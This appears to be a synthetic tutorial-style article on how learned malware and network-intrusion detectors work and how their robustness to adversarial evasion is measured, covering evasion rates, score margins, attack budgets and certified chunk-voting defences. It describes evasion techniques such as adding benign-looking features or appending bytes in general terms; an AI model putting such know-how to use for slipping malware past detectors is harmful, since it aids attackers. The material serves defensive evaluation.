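# Measuring the Reliability of Learned Malware Detectors under Adversarial Evasion

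## How learned malware detectors work and how they are evaded

Malware is software written to do harm, for example by stealing data or encrypting a victim's files for ransom. Antivirus programs long recognised it by signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small group of known files. A signature usually fails on a new file, even one that does the same thing as an old one, so researchers turned to machine learning, hoping to catch malware that no rule yet covered. A learned detector is a classifier that engineers train on many files labelled "malicious" or "benign" and then use to classify new files. The survey *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a similar shift in network intrusion detection over the past decade, from signatures and rules towards learned models.

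Attackers can change the file or the traffic until the detector no longer flags it, which researchers call evasion. Evasion makes a detector's reliability hard to measure, because most of the people who wrote the malware in an ordinary test set were not trying to get past that detector.

### From a file to a score

Nearly all learned detectors follow the same steps. Software first turns the sample into numbers called features. A trained model then combines the features into a single score, and the detector flags the sample if the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ most in how they turn samples into features.

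*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), a detector for Android apps, is the easiest to follow. It extracts eight kinds of text string from each app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares the hardware and permissions it requests, its components, and the system messages it responds to. The other four come from the code and cover restricted system functions, the permissions the code actually uses, suspicious functions and network addresses. The paper's collection of apps yielded roughly 545,000 different strings. Each string is a yes/no feature, so each app becomes a list of about 545,000 ones and zeros, nearly all of them zeros.

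Training gives every feature s a weight w_s, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has: f(x) = Σ w_s. The detector flags the app if f(x) is greater than a threshold t. For example, with invented weights, suppose an app has permission to send text messages (0.9), reads the phone's identity number (0.6) and contains a network address common in malware (0.7). Its score is 2.2, so a detector with a threshold of 1.0 flags it.

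EMBER, a public dataset with a baseline detector, is the usual reference for Windows programs. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, computed features for 1.1 million files. They chose the features using their knowledge of the Windows program format: file size, header fields, the functions a program imports and exports, the properties of its sections, how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and counts of readable text. A list of function names has no fixed length, so a hash function assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots, and different names can land in the same slot. Each file is represented by a vector of 2,351 numbers. The model computes a score by adding the outputs of 100 decision trees, each of which makes a series of checks on whether a given number exceeds a threshold. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, updated the dataset with 3.2 million files from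 six formats and lengthened the vector to 2,568 numbers.

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a neural network that takes the raw bytes of a program, about two million of them, as input instead of hand-made features. The network converts each byte to a short learned vector and applies 128 filters to successive stretches of 500 bytes. It then computes the score from only the strongest response of each filter, wherever in the file that response occurs. Ignoring position makes sense because the parts of a Windows program can appear in almost any order.

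Drebin, EMBER and MalConv all use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does. Its drawbacks, according to Raff and colleagues, are that it takes a lot of computing power and that some malware checks whether it is being observed and changes its behaviour if it is.

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) adds a third type of Windows detector, called certifiable, to the feature-based and raw-byte types. A certifiable detector classifies many noisy copies of a file, or many separate chunks of it, and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no change to the file below a certain size would change the result.

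A network-flow classifier classifies connections. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, Koshovyi et al., 2026) defines a flow as a sequence of packets that share source and destination address, source and destination port, and protocol. Common software groups both directions of the exchange and computes about 80 statistics from it, such as the duration, the packet counts and the gaps between packets. These statistics omit the packets' contents, but encryption, privacy rules and traffic volume often keep a detector from inspecting those anyway. The model that turns the statistics into a score can again be a set of decision trees or a neural network.

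### The threshold and the four outcomes

A lower threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms, so engineers usually set the threshold by choosing the false-positive rate they can tolerate. For example, Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, scored a set of benign flows and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so that about 1% of benign flows would score above it. The threshold in use is the detector's operating point, and every rate reported below depends on it.

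Two possible truths and two possible verdicts give four outcomes, which together form the confusion matrix. Anderson and Roth tested their baseline on 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files. At a threshold of 0.871 it detected 92.99% of the malware with a false-positive rate under 0.1%, which comes to these counts:

| | Detector flags the file | Detector passes the file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious file | True positive: about 92,990 | False negative: about 7,010 |
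| Benign file | False positive: under 100 | True negative: over 99,900 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious samples (the upper row) that the detector flags, TP/(TP + FN). The false-positive rate is the share of benign samples (the lower row) that it flags, FP/(FP + TN). Precision is the share of alarms (the first column) that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, (TP + TN) divided by the total.

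Accuracy and precision depend on how common malware is, and it makes up far less than half of the files on most computers. Suppose that 1,000 files in a million are malicious. At its looser threshold, which detects 98.2% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1%, the EMBER baseline catches 982 malicious files and raises 9,990 false alarms, so about one alarm in eleven is correct. At the stricter threshold, it catches 930 and raises up to 999 false alarms, so about half the alarms are correct. Accuracy is 99.0% in the first case and 99.89% in the second, both below the 99.9% that a program would score if it never flagged anything.

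Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false-positive rate for every possible threshold. A perfect detector has an area of 1. But this figure averages in thresholds that nobody would use. In one of Zaro's tests, a detector had an area of 0.949 for one type of attack but caught only 10% of those attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

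### Evasion, and why the program must still work

An evasion attack moves files from the true positives to the false negatives in the table. The attacker has no reason to alter benign files, so the lower row does not change and the false-positive rate carries no information about evasion.

In the invented Drebin example, an attacker may need to add only two features. Suppose two features common in harmless apps have weights of −0.7 each. Adding both lowers the score from 2.2 to 0.8, below the threshold, and the app still does everything it did before. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, explain why tests on Drebin usually allow only additions. Adding a permission doesn't affect the rest of an app, whereas removing a feature can mean removing the code that makes the app malicious.

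An attack on a malware detector succeeds only if the modified program evades detection, still runs and still does harm. Attacks on image classifiers don't face a similar constraint, because any grid of pixel values is an image. With software, a change to the numbers that a detector computes (the feature space) may not correspond to any real file or traffic (the problem space). *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this problem. A feature mapping φ takes a program z to its vector x = φ(z). An attack in feature space looks for a change δ such that the detector passes the vector x + δ. The attacker then needs a working malicious program z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. In general, no procedure computes such a program from the vector, and it may not exist.

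EMBER's 256 byte frequencies must add up to one, so a test that raises one and leaves the rest unchanged produces a vector that no file could have. Flow statistics are also tied together by identities, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. When Zaro altered flow vectors, between 74% and 93% of them broke at least one such identity, depending on the attack and its strength. Restoring the identities hardly changed the detection rates in that study, but even a consistent vector may not correspond to any sequence of packets that a computer could send. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own feature-space test.

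For a real attack, Pierazzi and colleagues require four things to be spelled out:

- which modifications the attacker can make;
- which behaviour must survive them;
- how plausible the result must look to a human analyst;
- which automatic clean-up it must withstand, such as the removal of code that never runs.

No general procedure can decide whether a modified program behaves like the original, so researchers run both on a set of tests and compare the results. Modifying a real program also has side effects. Inserting one function call may require importing other code, which switches on further features. The detector then scores x + δ + η, where η stands for the changes the attacker did not intend. These can raise or lower the score.

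Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a real evasion exists only if a feature-space evasion exists within the corresponding limits. A successful feature-space attack therefore does not prove that any real program can do the same. An exhaustive feature-space search that finds nothing does rule out real evasions, provided the limits on the vector cover every change that real modifications and their side effects can make to it. An ordinary attack that stops after some number of steps is not exhaustive, so its failure does not rule them out.

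### What the attacker knows and may spend

In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate which change lowers the score fastest. Few criminals have that much information. The argument for testing this way is that a defence should not depend on secrecy, and that defenders have full access to their own model. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit samples and see the model's output. Ponte and colleagues let the black-box attacker see scores, while McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, allow only the verdict, malicious or benign, which gives the attacker much less information. A transfer attack needs little or no contact with the target. The attacker modifies the malware to evade a substitute model and hopes that the target makes similar mistakes.

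Every test also sets an attack budget, because an attacker with no limits could replace the malware piece by piece with something else. The budget's unit depends on the detector. Melis and colleagues count the features that change, and Ponte and colleagues count inserted or replaced bytes. For flows, Zaro limits the change to each of the 42 features (out of 82) that the attacker can influence, and leaves those determined by the victim's machine unchanged. Black-box tests often cap the number of queries as well. An evasion figure means little without the attacker's budget and access, and studies that differ in either cannot be compared directly.

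### Adversarial training and concept drift

The most common way to harden a detector is adversarial training: engineers attack their own model, add the modified malware to the training data with the correct label, and train again. Formally, training normally picks the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of error on the examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each example instead:

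min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ Δ(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here y is the correct label and Δ(x) is the set of modifications that the defenders anticipated. How well the training protects a detector depends on this set. McFadden and colleagues found that the protection weakened as attackers gained modifications that the defenders had not trained against.

Detectors also get worse when nobody targets them, because new files look less and less like the training data. This change, called concept drift, happens as developers of benign programs move to new tools and libraries and as malware changes too. Drift is unintentional in most fields, but malware authors keep rewriting their programs partly to avoid detection, so McFadden and colleagues treat drift and evasion as intertwined. To measure drift, a study has to train on older files and test on newer ones. Joyce and colleagues trained on 52 weeks of files and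 tested on the following 12. A random split puts files from the same weeks in both the training and test sets, which can make a detector look much better than it is.

### What accuracy on untouched files leaves open

Even when a study uses dated files, a fixed false-positive rate and a large test set, a high detection rate shows only that the detector recognises the kind of malware that somebody collected and labelled. Labelling favours malware that is easy to detect. Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and they call their dataset relatively "easy" for that reason. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products they consulted had flagged at first, and their detectors did much worse on those files.

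A detector can also give correct verdicts for a bad reason. Raff and colleagues describe training data whose benign files came from a clean installation of Windows. Models trained on it learned to recognise files "from Microsoft" and failed on benign software from elsewhere. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found pitfalls of this general sort to be widespread. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues object more broadly that counts of correct and incorrect verdicts do not address whether a model is reliable.

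Even with perfect data, the four counts record only which side of the threshold each file falls on. Two detectors of Drebin's type could have identical confusion matrices, and no test on unmodified files would tell them apart, yet one could be much easier to evade. If the first relies on a single large weight, an attacker can cancel it out by adding one harmless-looking feature, whereas if the second spreads its decision over a hundred small weights, the attacker has to add dozens of features to get the same malware through.

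## What evasion rates, margins and error counts measure

An attack test records whether the detector flagged each original malware file, whether it flagged the modified version, and how much the attack changed the file. Researchers summarize these results as evasion rates, distances and error counts, but not always in the same way. The same test can give a detector an evasion rate of 9% or 20%, depending on which files are included in the denominator.

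### Which files the evasion rate counts

The usual denominator is the set of files that the detector flagged before the attack:

evasion rate = (files flagged before the attack and missed after it) / (files flagged before the attack)

*PhantomCall* (2026), a paper on a new attack against malware classifiers, uses this definition and calls it the most common metric in the field. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (Kozák and Jureček, 2023) applies it to antivirus products by discarding the files that a product missed before they were modified.

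Leaving out the files that the detector missed before the attack makes sense for measuring how well the attack works, because those files needed no attack. It makes less sense for measuring how much malware gets through. A detector that flags only the ten most blatant files in 1,000 malware files, and still flags all ten after the attack, has an evasion rate of 0% even though it misses the other 990.

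The miss rate under attack answers the question of how much gets through, since its denominator is all the malware. If D is the detection rate on unmodified malware and E the evasion rate, then

miss rate under attack = 1 − D(1 − E)

This assumes that attackers send the original whenever it already gets through, so that no modification turns a miss into a detection.

Two hypothetical detectors are tested on the same 1,000 malware files. A detects 950 of them and B detects 800. An attack then gets 190 of the detected files past A and 120 past B. B has the lower evasion rate, at 15% (120 of 800) compared with 20% for A (190 of 950). But A would be the better detector to run, because it misses 50 + 190 = 240 files in all (24%), while B misses 200 + 120 = 320 (32%).

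Papers sometimes count every file a detector misses after an attack as an evasion, including files it would have missed anyway. In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019) attacked neural networks that classify programs by the system functions they call. In their white-box test, the detection rate on 28,874 malware files fell to 9.9%, and they report 26,015 evasions, which is every file the network missed. In another of their tests, the undefended detector caught 88.3% of unmodified malware. If the rate was similar here, the network would have missed about 3,400 of the 26,015 files without an attack, and the evasion rate among files it would have detected was about 89% rather than 90%. The correction is small because almost every file evaded detection after the attack. With a weaker attack, or a detector that misses more malware to begin with, the correction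 can be larger than the effect of the attack.

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) also calculates the evasion rate as a share of all files submitted to the classifier. It reports the detector's recall on an "adversarial test set" as well. For one malware family, Mokes, the evasion rate is 95.83% but recall is 0.51, because this test set contains the original malware as well as modified copies. The published figures fit 48 originals, all detected, plus 46 modified files that evaded, which gives a recall of 48/94, or 0.51. Even if every modified file evaded, recall on a mixture like this would still be 0.5.

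*MalFox* (2020) reports its "evasive rate" as a share of antivirus products rather than of files. It uses results from VirusTotal, a website that runs a submitted file through dozens of these products. Of the products that flagged an original file, 56.2% on average passed the modified version. The paper counts an attack as effective if this share is above zero and fewer products flag the file than before, on the grounds that most users have only one or two products installed. By that standard, an attack succeeds if a single product changes its verdict, and the 56.2% doesn't show how often malware would get past any particular product.

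### Modified files that no longer work

Modification can break a program, and a broken program that the detector passes is no threat to anyone. Suppose a detector flags 800 files and the attack modifies all of them. The modification breaks 200, of which 180 pass the detector. Of the 600 that still work, 300 pass. Three evasion rates are now available:

- 60%, if every modified file that passes counts (480 of 800);
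- 37.5%, if only working files count as successes (300 of 800);
- 50%, if broken files also leave the denominator (300 of 600).

The 60% figure counts 180 files that no longer work as successes for the attack. The 50% figure fairly measures how often working modified malware evades the detector, but it leaves out the files the attack broke. By that measure, an attack that broke 99 of 100 files would score 100% if the remaining file evaded detection. The 37.5% figure is the natural choice for judging a detector's exposure, because it is the share of the attacker's originally detected files that still work and now evade detection.

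*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) reports the ordinary evasion rate separately from a "semantics preservation rate", the share of evading files that still behave like the original. *PhantomCall* follows this practice. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of detected files that became working evasions (here 60% × 62.5% = 37.5%), so readers can calculate that share whenever a paper reports both.

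In *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors*, Hu, Ebrahimi and Chen (2021) divide the number of files that both evade detection and still work by the number of files given to the attack. Their formula doesn't exclude files that the detector would have missed without the attack. One of their comparison methods, which only appends random bytes, "evaded" MalConv, the raw-byte network, for 2.79% of files. MalConv may have missed some of those files even without the added bytes. Researchers could count these by submitting the unmodified files as a control.

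The original malware samples need the same functional test as the modified copies. In *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), a study of Android malware, only 90% of the malicious apps worked before modification. Without that baseline, researchers would attribute existing failures to the attack.

### Comparing detectors on a common malware set

When a study compares several detectors, each one's evasion rate has its own denominator. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) compared nine versions of one detector, setting each version's threshold to give the same false-positive rate. Each version flagged a different set of malware, so they attacked only the files that all nine had flagged, which they call the common malware set.

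Applied to A and B, the rule reverses the ranking. Suppose both detectors flagged 780 of the files, and that 70 of these evade A and 117 evade B:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged before the attack, of 1,000 | 950 | 800 |
| Missed after modification | 190 | 120 |
| Evasion rate on its own detected files | 20% | 15% |
| Miss rate under attack | 24% | 32% |
| Evasion rate on the 780 common files | 9% | 15% |

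A's poor result in the third row came from the 170 files that only A had caught before the attack. The attack got 120 of them (71%) past A. B had already missed all 170, which helped its result because a file counts as evading a detector only if the detector flagged it before the attack.

Li and colleagues describe the common set as conservative because it contains only the most confidently detected malware. It is conservative in the sense that it excludes doubtful cases, but excluding them probably makes it underestimate how often an attacker would succeed. A's evasion rate is 9% on the common set and 20% on everything it detects.

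A weak detector also shrinks the common set for every detector in the comparison. Li and colleagues had more than 1,200 malware files for every test month, but their common sets ranged from 541 files down to 54. The version with the lowest evasion rate against one of their attacks, 3.2%, flagged only 31.3% of unmodified malware on average, so it missed over two thirds of the malware before any attack. They report both rates, and readers need both. Adding or dropping a detector changes the common set and therefore every detector's evasion rate, so the figures don't carry over to other studies. The common set is good for ranking detectors under one attack, but the miss rate under attack is better for estimating how much malware would get through.

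### Score margin and evasion distance

All of these rates treat a file as either caught or missed, regardless of how far its score is from the threshold. Within a single linear detector, a file far above the threshold is generally harder to sneak through than one just above it, but using this distance to compare files across detectors can be badly misleading.

Suppose a linear detector flags scores of 0 or more and gives a malicious file a score of 1.2, so the score margin is 1.2. The attacker may only add features, and each addition counts as one change. The two most strongly benign features that the file lacks have weights of −0.7 and −0.6. Adding only one feature leaves the score at 0.5 or higher, but adding these two lowers it to −0.1, so the evasion distance is two. If training had instead capped every weight at 0.1 in size and the file still scored 1.2, twelve additions would lower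 the score to 0, which the detector still flags. The file would need a thirteenth addition to evade detection, so the evasion distance would rise from two to thirteen while the margin stayed the same.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, derived the general relation. In a linear detector with yes/no features, one change can lower the score by at most the largest weight in absolute size, written ‖w‖∞. So

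evasion distance ≥ score margin / ‖w‖∞

This suggests capping the weights, as Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin, does. On Drebin's Android apps, averaged over ten random splits, the largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard version and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. With no attack, Sec-SVM's detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was only slightly lower than the standard version's. When an attacker with full knowledge of the model changed features, the standard version's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's took fifteen changes to fall that far. Two detectors with nearly the same error counts can thus differ more than sevenfold in the number of changes an attacker needs. The drawback is that Sec-SVM spreads its decision over many features, some of them redundant, while the standard version can rely on a few.

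The scale of margins is also arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by ten multiplies every margin by ten but changes no verdict or distance. Scores that look like probabilities also mislead, because they bunch up near 100%. In a live test by Huang and colleagues, a neural network classified a program as malware with 98.43% confidence. Adding one function call to the source code lowered the confidence to 88.88%, and adding the same call eight times lowered it to zero. The first drop looks modest, but on the log-odds scale, on which a network of this kind adds up its evidence, it runs from 4.1 to 2.1, about half the way to even odds.

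Decision trees and neural networks have no single largest weight to divide by, so bounding the distance requires some other proof of how fast the score can fall. Margins are still useful within one detector, such as for choosing which verdicts an analyst should double-check, but a large average margin is not evidence that a detector is hard to evade.

Evasion distance is closer to what one wants to know, but it is harder to measure. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, explains why an attack gives only an upper bound on this distance. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 8, the evasion distance is at most 8, but a change of size 3 might also have succeeded. A weak attack can therefore make a detector look stronger than it is. The study's partial remedy is to run many attacks and keep the smallest change that any of them found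 for each input. Further attacks may lower that figure, and the attacks alone can't show how far it is above the true distance. For linear detectors with yes/no features, one can compute the distance exactly by adding up the largest available weights. That result applies to feature vectors, however, and a real program may need more changes, or the changes may be impossible to make.

The distance also depends on the unit. Scionis and colleagues note that a model can resist small changes spread over the whole input and still be much weaker against large changes to a few places. The unit matters even more in malware, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its difficulty. Appending 10,000 bytes to the end of a file may be easier than rewriting 50 bytes of working code. Some studies therefore measure the attacker's effort more directly. *PhantomCall* reports how many evasions the attack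 produces per unit of time, and Jurečková and colleagues report the average number of queries per successful evasion. The query average leaves out failures, so an attack that succeeds quickly on two easy files and never on the rest still gets a low average.

### The security evaluation curve and its area

A single evasion rate belongs to a single attack budget. The security evaluation curve shows the detection rate at every budget up to some maximum. If d_i is the evasion distance of file i, and there are n malware files, the curve is

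ρ(ε) = (number of files with d_i > ε) / n

A file that the detector misses without any attack has a distance of 0. The curve therefore starts at the ordinary detection rate and falls as the attack budget grows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, recommends extending the budget until the attack succeeds on every input, and names the mean or median distance as the most useful single number.

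Many studies summarise the curve by the area under it, which turns out to be almost the same thing as the mean distance. Each file adds a height of 1/n to the curve from a budget of 0 up to its own distance, or up to the largest budget B if it survives that long. The area is thus

∫₀ᴮ ρ(ε) dε = (1/n) Σ min(d_i, B)

The area under the curve of detection rate against budget, up to a largest budget B, equals the mean evasion distance with every distance above B counted as B. Suppose three files have evasion distances of 2, 5 and 20, and B is 10. The detector catches all three files up to a budget of 2, two of them from 2 to 5, and one from 5 to 10. The area is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 5.67, and the capped mean is (2 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5.67. Dividing by B scales the result to between 0 and 1, which gives 0.57 here.

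The area alone doesn't show which detector is better at a given budget. By the identity, a second detector on which all three files have a distance of 6 has an area of 6 and ranks above the first. If the largest budget, B, is raised to 20, the first detector's area grows to 9 while the second's stays at 6. Both rankings are valid, because the second detector is better against an attacker who can make four changes and the first is better against one who can make eight. The two curves cross, and the choice of B determines which side of the crossing gets more weight in the area.

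Rankings of real models can change with the attack budget. Scionis and colleagues tested published image classifiers at budgets beyond the one a popular leaderboard uses. In one of their settings 17 defences moved by at least five places, and in another all ten models moved by at least two. Among Windows malware detectors, Ponte and colleagues found areas under the curve of 0.80 for decision trees on EMBER features and 0.79 for a neural network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes or so of a file. These areas are nearly equal, but the network did better only once the attack had injected a few megabytes, so a reader who cares about small, inconspicuous changes would want to see the curve.

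Ponte and colleagues compute the score by dividing by the largest change that any attack made to any file in the benchmark, measured as the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced. If that change were five megabytes, a detector that could be evaded on every file by changing 500 bytes would score 0.0001, and one that withstood changes of up to 50,000 bytes would score 0.01. Both scores are close to zero, although the attacker must change a hundred times as many bytes to evade the second detector. Plotting the budget on a logarithmic scale, or also reporting the median distance, would show the difference.

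### Error counts and base rates

An evasion rate is informative only alongside a false-positive rate. A detector that flags every file has an evasion rate of 0% and an infinite evasion distance, but it is useless. Huang and colleagues found a less extreme case when they compared defences. Their undefended detector caught 30.4% of a set of modified malware. Adversarial training raised this to 93.1%, and compressing the features to 19 numbers raised it to 91.3%. However, adversarial training left the false-positive rate at about 0.5%, while compression raised it from 3.6% to 32.6%.

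What such a rate means in practice depends on the base rate, the share of files that are malicious. In the earlier example of a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, a false-positive rate of 1% meant 9,990 false alarms. The compressed detector's 32.6% would mean more than 325,000. With π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

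precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Evasion lowers precision further without changing the false-positive rate. In the same example, the EMBER baseline caught 982 malicious files, and about one alarm in eleven was correct. If an attack lets half of those 982 files evade detection, precision falls to under 5%. Analysts then have nearly as many alarms to read as before but find half as many malicious files.

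Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued from this arithmetic that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does. For half the alarms to be correct, F has to be about πD, which is about 0.1% when one file in a thousand is malicious and about 0.001% when one event in 100,000 is. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most learned intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1%, and that 0.1% was a rare exception.

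*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a classifier for malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they later traced to the base rate. They advise against tightening the threshold much further because they would rather have analysts sift through false alarms than miss an intrusion. This is reasonable if there are enough analysts to do the work, so the choice of operating point depends on staffing as much as on the model.

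Reviews of the field disagree somewhat about which summary metric to use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends precision and recall for rare events, but warns that precision is misleading if the test set contains too much malware. *MoAT*, a review of more than 100 detection methods from 2018 to 2022, prefers the area under the ROC curve on the grounds that it is robust to shifts in the data. The area is unaffected by the ratio of malicious to benign files, but it can change when the files themselves change. It also averages over thresholds that would produce more false alarms than any analyst could handle. A sensible compromise, recommended in *Dos and Don'ts*, is to compute the area only up to the highest tolerable false-positive rate. The paper also advises discussing false positives in relation to the number of benign files, so that readers can work out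 the analysts' workload.

### How much a small test can show

All these figures come from samples, and attack tests are often small because modifying and checking programs takes time. Suppose an attack fails on all 300 files in a test. If the files are independent and the true evasion rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The test therefore rules out evasion rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not smaller ones.

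Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the 95% confidence interval for an event's rate runs from 0 to 3/n when the event never occurs in n trials. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require it for side effects that never occurred in a trial, since their absence does not show that a drug is free of them. By the same rule, showing that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 benign files without a false alarm.

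Rates above zero are uncertain too. If 20 files in 100 evade, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. In the example of A and B, the gap between 9% and 15% on 780 files is too large to be luck. The same gap could be luck on the smallest common set of Li and colleagues, which has only 54 files. Three evasions in that set give a rate of 5.6%, with an interval from about 2% to 15%.

The results of Jurečková and colleagues include both cases. They compared ordinary adversarial training with a longer procedure that repeats the cycle of attack and retraining. Their percentages fit test sets of 50 malware files for the family DCRat, 48 for Mokes and 53 for Strab. With the longer procedure, the evasion rate for DCRat fell from 90% (45 files) to 0%, which chance cannot explain. For Mokes it fell from 6.25% (three files) to 0%. By the rule of three, zero evasions in 48 trials is compatible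 with a true rate of about 6%, so the Mokes result doesn't show that the longer procedure helped. For Strab, they report that the average number of queries per successful evasion rose from 31 to 3,118. But the evasion rate after the longer procedure was 1.89%, or one file of 53, so the new average is a single observation.

These intervals account only for chance in which files were drawn from one pool. They assume the files are independent, but malware comes in families of near-copies, and 300 variants of one program may amount to little more than one trial. Evasion rates also differ widely between families. After the same adversarial training, the rates in that study were 6.25% for Mokes, 45.28% for Strab and 90% for DCRat. The pooled rate is 48%, which matches none of the three and would change with the mix of families. Hu and colleagues found a narrower spread across eight categories of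 malware, from 19% for backdoors to 28% for viruses. They suggest file size as a reason, since 10 kilobytes of added content make up more of a small file. Finding no evasions in 300 trials limits the success rate only for the attack the researchers ran, on files like the ones they used, and a better attack could succeed more often.

### Using the three together

A low evasion rate on its own has several possible explanations. The detector may flag nearly everything, in which case the false-positive count will be high. It may catch only blatant malware, in which case the detection rate on unmodified malware will be low. Or the researchers may have allowed too small a budget, in which case the evasion distances will cluster just above it.

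Error counts are measured at a fixed operating point and workload, but they barely distinguish standard Drebin from Sec-SVM, even though evading Drebin takes two changes and evading Sec-SVM takes fifteen. These distances count edits to feature vectors, and only an evasion rate computed on programs that still run can show whether an attacker can make those edits in practice. The score margin is the easiest to measure because it requires no attack, but it supports a conclusion about distance only when we know something about how much one change can move the score.

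Some benchmarks merge several of these figures into one score, so readers can't recover the individual figures. It is more useful to publish a row for each file that gives its score before the attack, the smallest change that let it evade detection, and whether the modified program still worked. If the benign files' scores were also published, readers could recompute the detection rate and the false-positive rate at any threshold. They could recompute the evasion rate for any budget up to the largest one tested, but only at the threshold used in the attack. If somebody later tested another detector on the same files, readers could also build a common malware set for the two detectors.

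## Proofs that a detector cannot be evaded within limits

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit, including changes nobody has thought of yet, alters the detector's decision on a particular file. It therefore gives a lower bound on the file's evasion distance, whereas attacks can give only an upper bound. Testing every possible change is infeasible. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculate in *RS-Del* that it would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the detector for edits of up to 128 bytes. Researchers instead design detectors whose structure limits how much any change can affect the output.

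### Voting by chunks

The simplest design cuts a file into pieces, classifies each piece separately and goes with the majority. Suppose a file has 40 pieces, of which 29 come out malicious and 11 benign. Changing one piece can at worst turn a malicious vote into a benign one, which narrows the gap of 18 votes by two. After eight changed pieces the worst possible count is 21 to 19, so the detector still flags the file. In general, a change that touches at most k pieces cannot alter the result if the vote margin exceeds 2k. (Nine changed pieces could produce a tie. The two detectors described below treat ties as malicious, so they would certify nine.)

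This guarantee is deterministic and holds whatever model classifies the pieces and however much the attacker knows about it. It is stated as a number of changed pieces, which must be converted to bytes to describe an attack. A single stretch of p bytes touches at most ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 pieces of size w, where the extra piece allows for a stretch that starts partway through one. If the pieces in the example are 50 kilobytes each, the certificate for eight pieces covers any change to one stretch of up to 350 kilobytes. It doesn't cover ten single-byte changes in ten different pieces. Chunk voting is therefore strong against one large block of new content but weak, at least in theory, against small edits scattered through the code.

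*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to MalConv, the raw-byte network, by cutting its two-megabyte input into 4 to 24 equal windows. Certified accuracy here is the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly by a margin large enough that changing any two windows cannot alter the result. Ordinary MalConv was 98.61% accurate and had no certificate.

| Windows | Size of each window | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
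| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30% | 49.17% |
| 24 | about 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

Accuracy falls with smaller windows because a single window is less likely to contain enough malicious material to recognise. Each row's guarantee covers a different length, so the last column is not a like-for-like comparison, even though small windows seem to do better there. Two windows are enough to cover any stretch of 512 KB in the top row, but only 85 KB in the bottom row.

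Certified accuracy also counts malware and benign files together. With four windows, a benign file can never be certified, because it would need a lead of more than four votes. The 12.2% must therefore be all malware, and since about half of the test files were malicious, roughly a quarter of the malware was certified. That share would be more useful to report, because attackers gain little by making a benign file look malicious.

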